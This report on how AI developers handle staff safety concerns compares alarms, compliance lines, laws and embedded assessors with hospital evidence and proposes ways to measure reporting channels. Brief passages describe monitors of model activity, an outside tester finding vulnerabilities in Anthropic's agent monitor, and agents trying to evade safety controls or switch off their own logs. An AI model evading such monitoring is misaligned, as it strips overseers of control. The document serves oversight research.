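OpenAI also introduced an alarm for its training and testing. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

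This arrangement deals with several problems that nurses face. Nobody has to decide whether to call, three professional groups get the same alert at the same time, and the work stops if they can't agree. The person who wants to carry on has to convince the others, whereas in an ordinary launch dispute the person who is worried has to do the convincing.

The monitoring could still fail. A research team whose experiment is at stake has a motive to find that an alarm is false, and if most alarms are false, people will get used to clearing them, as doctors did with calls about slightly low readings. The detectors also miss anything OpenAI didn't design them to find. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It has not published how many alarms there have been or how many led to a pause.

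### Reporting a concern at OpenAI

Many worries don't trigger a threshold or an alarm. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns first in ordinary meetings, where people know the context. Staff who are uncomfortable doing that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) says the line opened in April 2024.

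The company handles safety concerns quite differently from misconduct, such as fraud or harassment:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated deadline |
| Process | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance consults experts, without a formal investigation |
| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
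| News for the person who reported | An update within 30 days, in most cases | A message when the review is over |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days for some types of report | None specified |

An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so some safety reports get the stricter treatment. For the rest, Compliance mainly checks whether someone with power has heard the concern, which is the fourth of the six steps. This check could get the hypothetical tester's report to someone with power after the product manager had put it on a list of minor bugs. It would do little if that person overrode the concern, because Compliance could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision and close the case.

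A fair argument for this limit is that well-informed people disagree about safety, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule an expert. Compliance can pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, and the board can reverse a decision. But the policy doesn't entitle the employee to insist on either step. When an OpenAI employee calls the Integrity Line, Compliance reviews whether her concern should go further, whereas a nurse's call to a rapid response team brings the team to the patient.

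OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) warns that company policies don't usually give employees rights they can enforce in court. It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Keeping a concern inside the company therefore doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation, though the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, since most people who report a problem probably tell their employer first.

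OpenAI's policy lets staff approach regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company. But an independent evaluator such as METR isn't a public authority, and OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee could therefore be protected for sending a document to California's attorney general but fired for sending it to METR. That distinction may have mattered in the dismissals of October 2026.

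### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties apply even to large developers that have published little about their own channels. The monthly updates go further than OpenAI's own policy, in which the company promises only a message at the end of the process.

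But the act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would normally qualify, but a product manager or a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not, and would then have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. This is a weakness because the act gives most protection to the profession that people already expect to object.

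SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it's unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives an employee's report more weight because it makes a safety concern a legal risk, and companies seem to listen to lawyers more than to ethics staff. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to use phrases such as "as appropriate" that make their commitments hard to violate.

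European Union rules protect more kinds of people. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, they can cover contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They also protect some disclosures to the press or civil society groups, for instance when someone has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. An employee may find it hard to know in advance whether a disclosure qualifies.

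From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. For staff, the main effect is that a manager who ignores a warning will have less time to keep any resulting incident quiet. Illinois will go further from 2028, requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its law on safety frameworks.

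### Outside reviewers

Homewood and colleagues proposed voluntary reviews of this kind in May 2025, after Anthropic and G42 had committed to them. A reviewer would check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Staff might benefit directly, because research on audits in other fields suggests that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But they might also censor themselves, especially if their boss arranged the interview.

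Developers have a serious reason to hesitate to use outside reviewers, because reviewers can leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as tracking which files reviewers read.

They also set out what a company could do if it fails a review. Their minimal version requires no delays, while in the comprehensive version the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only the comprehensive version would let a failed review directly hold up a launch. Even then, full compliance may change little, as Ontario's experience with surgical checklists suggests.

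Charnock and colleagues proposed a more ambitious arrangement in September 2026, in which "embedded assessors" would work inside an AI company with roughly the access of a senior safety researcher, including access to its monitoring systems, documents, meetings and message channels. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

Two AI developers have let outside researchers investigate their systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, had no direct access to some of the relevant data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.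 The first pilot is decent evidence that an outsider can find flaws that insiders miss. But both pilots were small, and finding a flaw covers only the first two of the six steps.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessors, Anthropic on a continuing basis. xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, while the company could remove only sensitive information. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

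Under this plan the assessors could not stop a launch themselves, but they could make it embarrassing. Staff could also mention a worry to an assessor in an ordinary meeting without first deciding whether it deserves a formal report. The terms would need to specify what staff may tell assessors. Until they do, OpenAI employees who remember Tomek Korbak's dismissal have good reason to tell assessors as little as possible.

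### What nobody has counted

Each of these structures has a rough equivalent in hospitals, often with better evidence:

| Structure at AI developers | Nearest hospital remedy | Best evidence for the hospital remedy | What is public about the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Calling criteria for a rapid response team | Harm, in a randomised trial: no significant difference | Used for Astra, and OpenAI delayed work |
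| Alarms that can pause training | Software that alerts the rapid response team | Harm, without randomisation: fewer deaths | In operation, with no count of pauses |
| Advisory groups and board committees | A list of senior people to phone | Staff opinions, in one survey | In place, with no count of rejected advice or reversals |
| Anonymous lines and reporting policies | Freedom to Speak Up Guardians | Counts of cases and staff opinions | In place, with no count of reports |
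| Compliance reviews and audits | Public reporting of checklist use | Harm, before and after: no significant change | Promised by some companies, and compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Embedded assessors | Outreach nurses who work on the wards | Harm, in one randomised trial: fewer deaths | Two short pilots, one of which found new flaws |

The comparisons are loose, and a good result in a hospital doesn't carry over to a software company. For example, an outreach nurse treats patients, while an assessor writes reports. But the table suggests which structures deserve a proper test first. Embedded assessors are one candidate, because they most resemble outreach nurses, who have some of the better evidence behind them.

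Astra is the only case in the table where one of these structures was clearly followed by a change in a company's plans. The later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a release, but OpenAI has not said whether the advisory group, the board or a reporting channel played any part.

No leading developer appears to have published how many safety concerns its staff raise through formal channels, how many reach the board, or how often executives reject their advisers' recommendations. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether any of these structures reduces harm, either. But companies can choose to publish sensitive counts, as OpenAI did with its referrals to the police.

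A count of reports would be most useful alongside their outcomes, such as how many led to a delay, a new test or a fix. A count of zero would also be useful, because a company with thousands of employees and no reports probably has a channel that nobody trusts or has heard of.

The first official figures may come from California. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027, of the reports received from AI employees under the act. These totals will not include concerns that stayed inside a company.

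## How far does the comparison with hospitals hold, and how could a developer test its own channels?

A developer that wants to count its staff's concerns can borrow methods from hospitals, but it should first ask how much of the hospital evidence applies to it, because AI developers differ from hospitals in several ways that could make hospitals a poor guide. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, but one of them, commercial rivalry, is a problem that a single company has no good way to fix internally.

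### Rare harms and disputed harms

Hospitals treat thousands of similar patients and can count how many die. An AI developer releases a handful of major models a year, each different from the last, and the disasters that worry its safety staff most have never happened. The developer therefore can't judge a new reporting line by whether fewer catastrophes follow.

A developer can count near misses instead. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes these as early warnings that reveal an organisation's weak points before an accident does. Developers have plenty of them, such as an agent that tries to get round a safety control and fails. But some AI researchers fear dangers that would appear at full scale without any smaller version first, and counting near misses would not detect these.

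A developer can also measure the steps that come before harm. The MERIT trial was useful partly because it showed how often staff failed to call for help. A company can similarly check whether anyone answers its testers' warnings. A prompt answer doesn't prove that a model is safer, but a warning is unlikely to make it safer if nobody answers.

Disagreement about what counts as harm is a separate problem. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, while the aims of AI developers, users and everyone else affected often conflict. Experts also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety should concentrate on present harm, especially to marginalised communities, and should reject questions about risk from hypothetical future systems.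 The more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 petition were worried about such systems.

Clinicians agree less than this contrast suggests. Swiss nurses, for example, thought it more dangerous than doctors did when a senior doctor wasn't wearing gloves. But people can agree on narrow questions if they have written criteria. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of doctors who dismissed automatic warnings about prescriptions. In the studies that measured agreement, reviewers agreed closely on whether a dismissal was justified, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

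Most of those reviewers were pharmacists or doctors with published guidelines to consult, so AI staff would find a similar review harder. A developer could at least write down in advance that an agent switching off its own log counts as a safety concern. Staff could apply that rule even if they disagreed about the risk of human extinction.

### Licences, duties and rivals

A nurse who refuses an unsafe order can appeal to a professional code and a duty to the patient that exist independently of her employer. Mittelstadt points out that AI development, by contrast, has no licensing, no long-established standard of good practice and no duty to put the public ahead of the company. Developers may also never see the people their decisions harm, and he cites research suggesting that this distance makes unethical conduct more likely. He was writing in 2019 about ethical principles, not reporting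 channels. Several laws have since begun to protect AI employees who report serious dangers, but they don't create a professional duty for testers to refuse unsafe orders.

Professional duties alone do not prevent silence or bad decisions, since the surgeons and the chief executive in Bristol were all doctors. The lack of such duties in AI labs matters most for remedies that rely on a person's conscience. An AI developer, as an employer, can require someone to answer a concern without waiting for a profession to form.

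Commercial rivalry is a harder objection to the comparison. Hospitals need money too, but Mittelstadt calls the similarity superficial because hospitals work under strict rules meant to stop them from putting profit before patients. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor within weeks. Under enough pressure, managers may even change how they measure a risk instead of reducing it. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank changed core assumptions in its risk model after its own stress test showed that a rise in interest rates could hurt it. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced the bank to sell bonds at a loss, and it collapsed.

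No internal channel can remove this pressure, because only a rule that binds all competitors could make a rival wait. Warnings can still succeed despite the rivalry, as OpenAI's delay of Astra shows, and Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts can move to firms they consider serious about safety. A good record of concerns would also show how often a company overrode them because of a competitor's release date, which its board may otherwise have to guess.

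### When borrowed practices become ritual

Hospitals borrowed many of their safety ideas from high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) lists the five principles that researchers usually attribute to these organisations. Staff treat near misses as lessons, resist simple explanations, watch daily operations closely for trouble, keep correcting errors to limit the damage, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. The last principle would help a junior tester in a dispute with a product manager, but only if the two agreed on what expertise the problem needed.

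Hospitals are still an incomplete example of this approach. Chassin and Loeb (2013) wrote in *High-Reliability Health Care* that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout. Morales and colleagues found only 11 studies that met their criteria, many of them one-off surveys. One of the better studies compared the 18 US veterans' facilities that adopted the principles first with 121 others. Staff in the 18 reported more safety events, but the rate of serious events did not differ significantly. In a network of 32 children's hospitals, serious events fell by about a third in three years, though other improvements in care could explain some of the drop.

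In online debates about whether AI companies should copy high-reliability organisations, sceptics worry that borrowed practices will become empty routines. Nuclear operators face the hazards on their checklists every day, so they keep seeing why the checklists exist. The worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and mostly threaten other people. Engineers used to pointless security procedures may assume that a new safety form exists to protect managers from blame, and fill it in as a formality. One participant suggested imitating chip designers instead, who develop new products in stages and employ large teams to look for faults before release.

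Kroll and colleagues argue that documentation can help people work through a risk, but can also become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" that the accounting scholar Michael Power described. Ontario's near-perfect figures for checklist use may reflect such a ritual.

Other recent papers still recommend the approach. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that AI safety research needs the same preoccupation with failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check whether a company's culture actively looks for hidden weaknesses, not just whether the company has policies. An auditor would need better evidence than managers' assurances, and the clearest would be cases in which a concern changed a decision.

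Some people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) might not accept that test. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed the agency's formal routes for dissent. Interviewees largely agreed that the NRC should keep these routes even if they never changed a decision, because staff should be able to express a differing view and get a formal response. That is a good reason to have a channel, but if an AI developer's channel never changed anything, its staff would learn that speaking up is futile, even if they always got a courteous reply.

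### Permission to object

The title *Unsafe at any AUC* plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy. Kroll and colleagues argue that before many disasters, people knew about the danger but their organisations failed to act. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead because of pressures at NASA and its contractor.

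Kroll and colleagues conclude that "being permitted to raise a concern is not the same as avoiding the outcome". In their view, the outcome depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, rather than argue it afresh each time. Appointing an official critic doesn't solve the problem. They cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or other people saw it as a formality.

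Their best example of such an agreement is the error budget, which engineers at Google and other large technology companies use to keep online services running. The budget is how much a service may fail in a given period. A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Once a service has used up its budget, the company can hold back new features. Executives can often override this, but the engineers deliberately make overrides difficult and require a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think office politics persist under an error budget, but much of the argument moves to when executives set the budget, before anyone has a launch to defend.

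This is a strong argument against a channel that merely collects concerns, and the hospital evidence supports it. In New Jersey, the cardiologist heard emphatic objections and insisted on the drug anyway. But Kroll and colleagues draw mostly on disasters, where any warnings had failed, and they don't count warnings that worked or warnings that were wrong. Error budgets also suit downtime because computers can measure it to the second and it costs the company money. Neither is true of a tester's unease about a new model, and a company can't commit in advance to act on a concern that no one has had yet.

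A company can still decide in advance how it will respond to such a worry. For instance, any unresolved concern about deception could delay a launch by three days, and a named executive could then have to give written reasons for going ahead. According to Harrison, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to explain why in a memo. For dangers it can describe, a company can go further. It could decide now that if an agent switches off its log in any test, the release will wait until testers have run 400 more sessions.

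The hospital lessons that still apply despite these objections are mostly about procedure. A developer can define some warning signs in advance, require someone to respond, and stop people from mocking those who raise concerns. It can't rely on hospital estimates of how much harm these measures prevent, so it will have to measure how well its own channels work.

### Four ways to measure a channel

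The simplest test a developer could run is to keep a log of concerns. For each one, the log would record the date, the profession of the person who raised it, who received it, when the recipient gave a proper reply, who made the decision and why, and whether anything changed. Automatic acknowledgements would not count as replies. The log would cover the last four of the six steps, from speaking up to a real change. It would miss concerns that people never raised, so the company would also need an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had kept any to themselves.

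The NRC has kept some figures of this kind. It has one route for staff who disagree with a draft decision and another for disagreements with an established position. NRC (2014) reported that staff had used the second route 28 times since 2004. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff now use the two routes about ten times a year or less, and disagreements over drafts have historically taken 59 business days to resolve. That gives the agency a baseline for its target of 11 to 15 days. It averaged 7.5 in two trial cases, but two cases are too few to test the change, and speed doesn't show whether the answers were right. The change also comes partly from government pressure for faster licensing, so the NRC should check that dissenters still get a proper hearing.

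A record of overrides would help show whether the people who go ahead are usually right. When an executive overrides a concern, the executive and the person who raised it would each write down what they expect to happen, and by when. Reviewers would later compare these predictions with events, ideally without knowing who made which. Hospital researchers have similarly assessed doctors' decisions to dismiss warnings about prescriptions. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors dismissed between 46% and 96% of warnings, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate. All five studies that examined harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate dismissals. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are reckless or that the warnings are bad, and the only way to find out which is to check later events.

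If the company heeds a concern and cancels a release, this record cannot include what the model would have done in public. Testers can partly make up for this by keeping the model in a sandbox to see whether the behaviour they feared appears. A decision to override a concern can also turn out well by luck, so reviewers should judge the reasons for it as well as the result.

A developer could test the people who receive warnings by sending them made-up concerns. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, sent four made-up inquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines of nearly 250 large American companies. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. More than 90% replied in good time, although a reply doesn't show that anyone would have investigated properly. Soltes did not ask for the companies'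 consent, and his university's lawyers worried about liability for misrepresentation, so he worded the messages to make an expensive investigation unlikely.

An AI developer that tests itself can get consent. It could tell managers that a few test concerns will arrive over the next six months, let anyone opt out, and reveal each test soon afterwards. Everyone would have to treat every concern as real until told otherwise, because a manager who mistook a real warning for a test could do great harm. The company could also use these tests to measure how much professional subcultures matter. It could send managers the same report of a missing log, choosing at random whether the sender is a safety tester, an engineer or a product manager, and compare the replies.

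A company can test whether a new channel improves anything by introducing it to one team at a time, in random order. Every team gets it eventually, and the teams still waiting serve as a comparison. NHS England gave up that comparison when it let hospitals volunteer to adopt Martha's Rule first. A trial should be short because AI companies often reorganise their teams.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer answers half of its staff's safety concerns within a week. It hopes to raise this to 75% with a new rule that a duty officer must reply. It sends each non-urgent concern, by lot, down either the old route or the new one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power of the test), and uses the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of concerns needed on each route:

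n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.625 × 0.375) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25))² ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 58

Here 0.625 is the average of the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The developer needs about 116 concerns altogether. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Rise in the share answered within a week | Concerns needed on each route | Time for a team that raises four a month |
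|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 388 | About 16 years |
| 50% to 75% | 58 | 29 months |
| 50% to 90% | 20 | 10 months |

After 29 months, the team's manager and all of its models will probably have changed. Formal dissents are even rarer. The NRC has about 2,800 full-time-equivalent staff by its own figures, and at ten dissents a year it would take more than eleven years to collect 116. A developer should therefore log ordinary concerns from meetings and messages, not just those that reach a hotline.

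If the company assigns whole teams to the new rule instead of single concerns, it needs more concerns, because one manager's replies tend to resemble each other. If each team contributes 15 concerns and replies within a team have a correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, to about 99 in each group. That takes seven teams per group, which a small developer may not have.

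A test of actual harm would need to be far larger. If one concern in a hundred ended in serious harm, and the new route halved that rate, the developer would need about 4,700 concerns on each route to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

A small safety team therefore shouldn't expect a conclusive statistical result. If six of its twelve concerns got an answer within a week, its long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. But someone can read all twelve and find out why the other six weren't answered in time. The team can also record how many days each reply took, which is more informative than recording only whether it came within a week. Or it can pool its figures with those of other developers that use the same definitions.

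### How counting distorts reporting

Managers who know that someone is counting replies sent within a week can improve the figure by sending replies with no substance. They can also relabel a concern as a bug, or let staff know that they would prefer to hear concerns privately. Having someone outside the team judge a sample of the replies should catch the empty ones, but it won't reveal concerns that were only raised in private.

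The number of concerns is even easier to misread. Howell, Burns and colleagues analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), at a time when regulators used reporting rates to help judge hospital safety. About 70% of the incidents had caused no harm, and a hospital's reporting rate had no significant link with its death rate. Hospitals received more reports where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told them what had changed as a result. They received fewer where staff thought their employer punished people. These correlations were weak (0.26 at most), and they can't show whether the staff's views or the reporting rates came first.

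The professions again differed in what they reported. Doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths, and pharmacies reported unusually many incidents that had done no harm. However, only 16% of the reports recorded the reporter's job. An AI developer's count of reports could likewise rise because the company had hired more investigators, even if its models had become no more dangerous.

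Harrison likewise did not accept the number of cases as a measure of how well the NRC's routes worked. A developer should therefore not set targets for the number of concerns or tie bonuses to it. Harrison also thought it essential that people who dissent are not put off doing so again. A developer can easily check this a month after each decision by asking the person who raised the concern whether they would raise another, and paying most attention to the answers from people it overruled.
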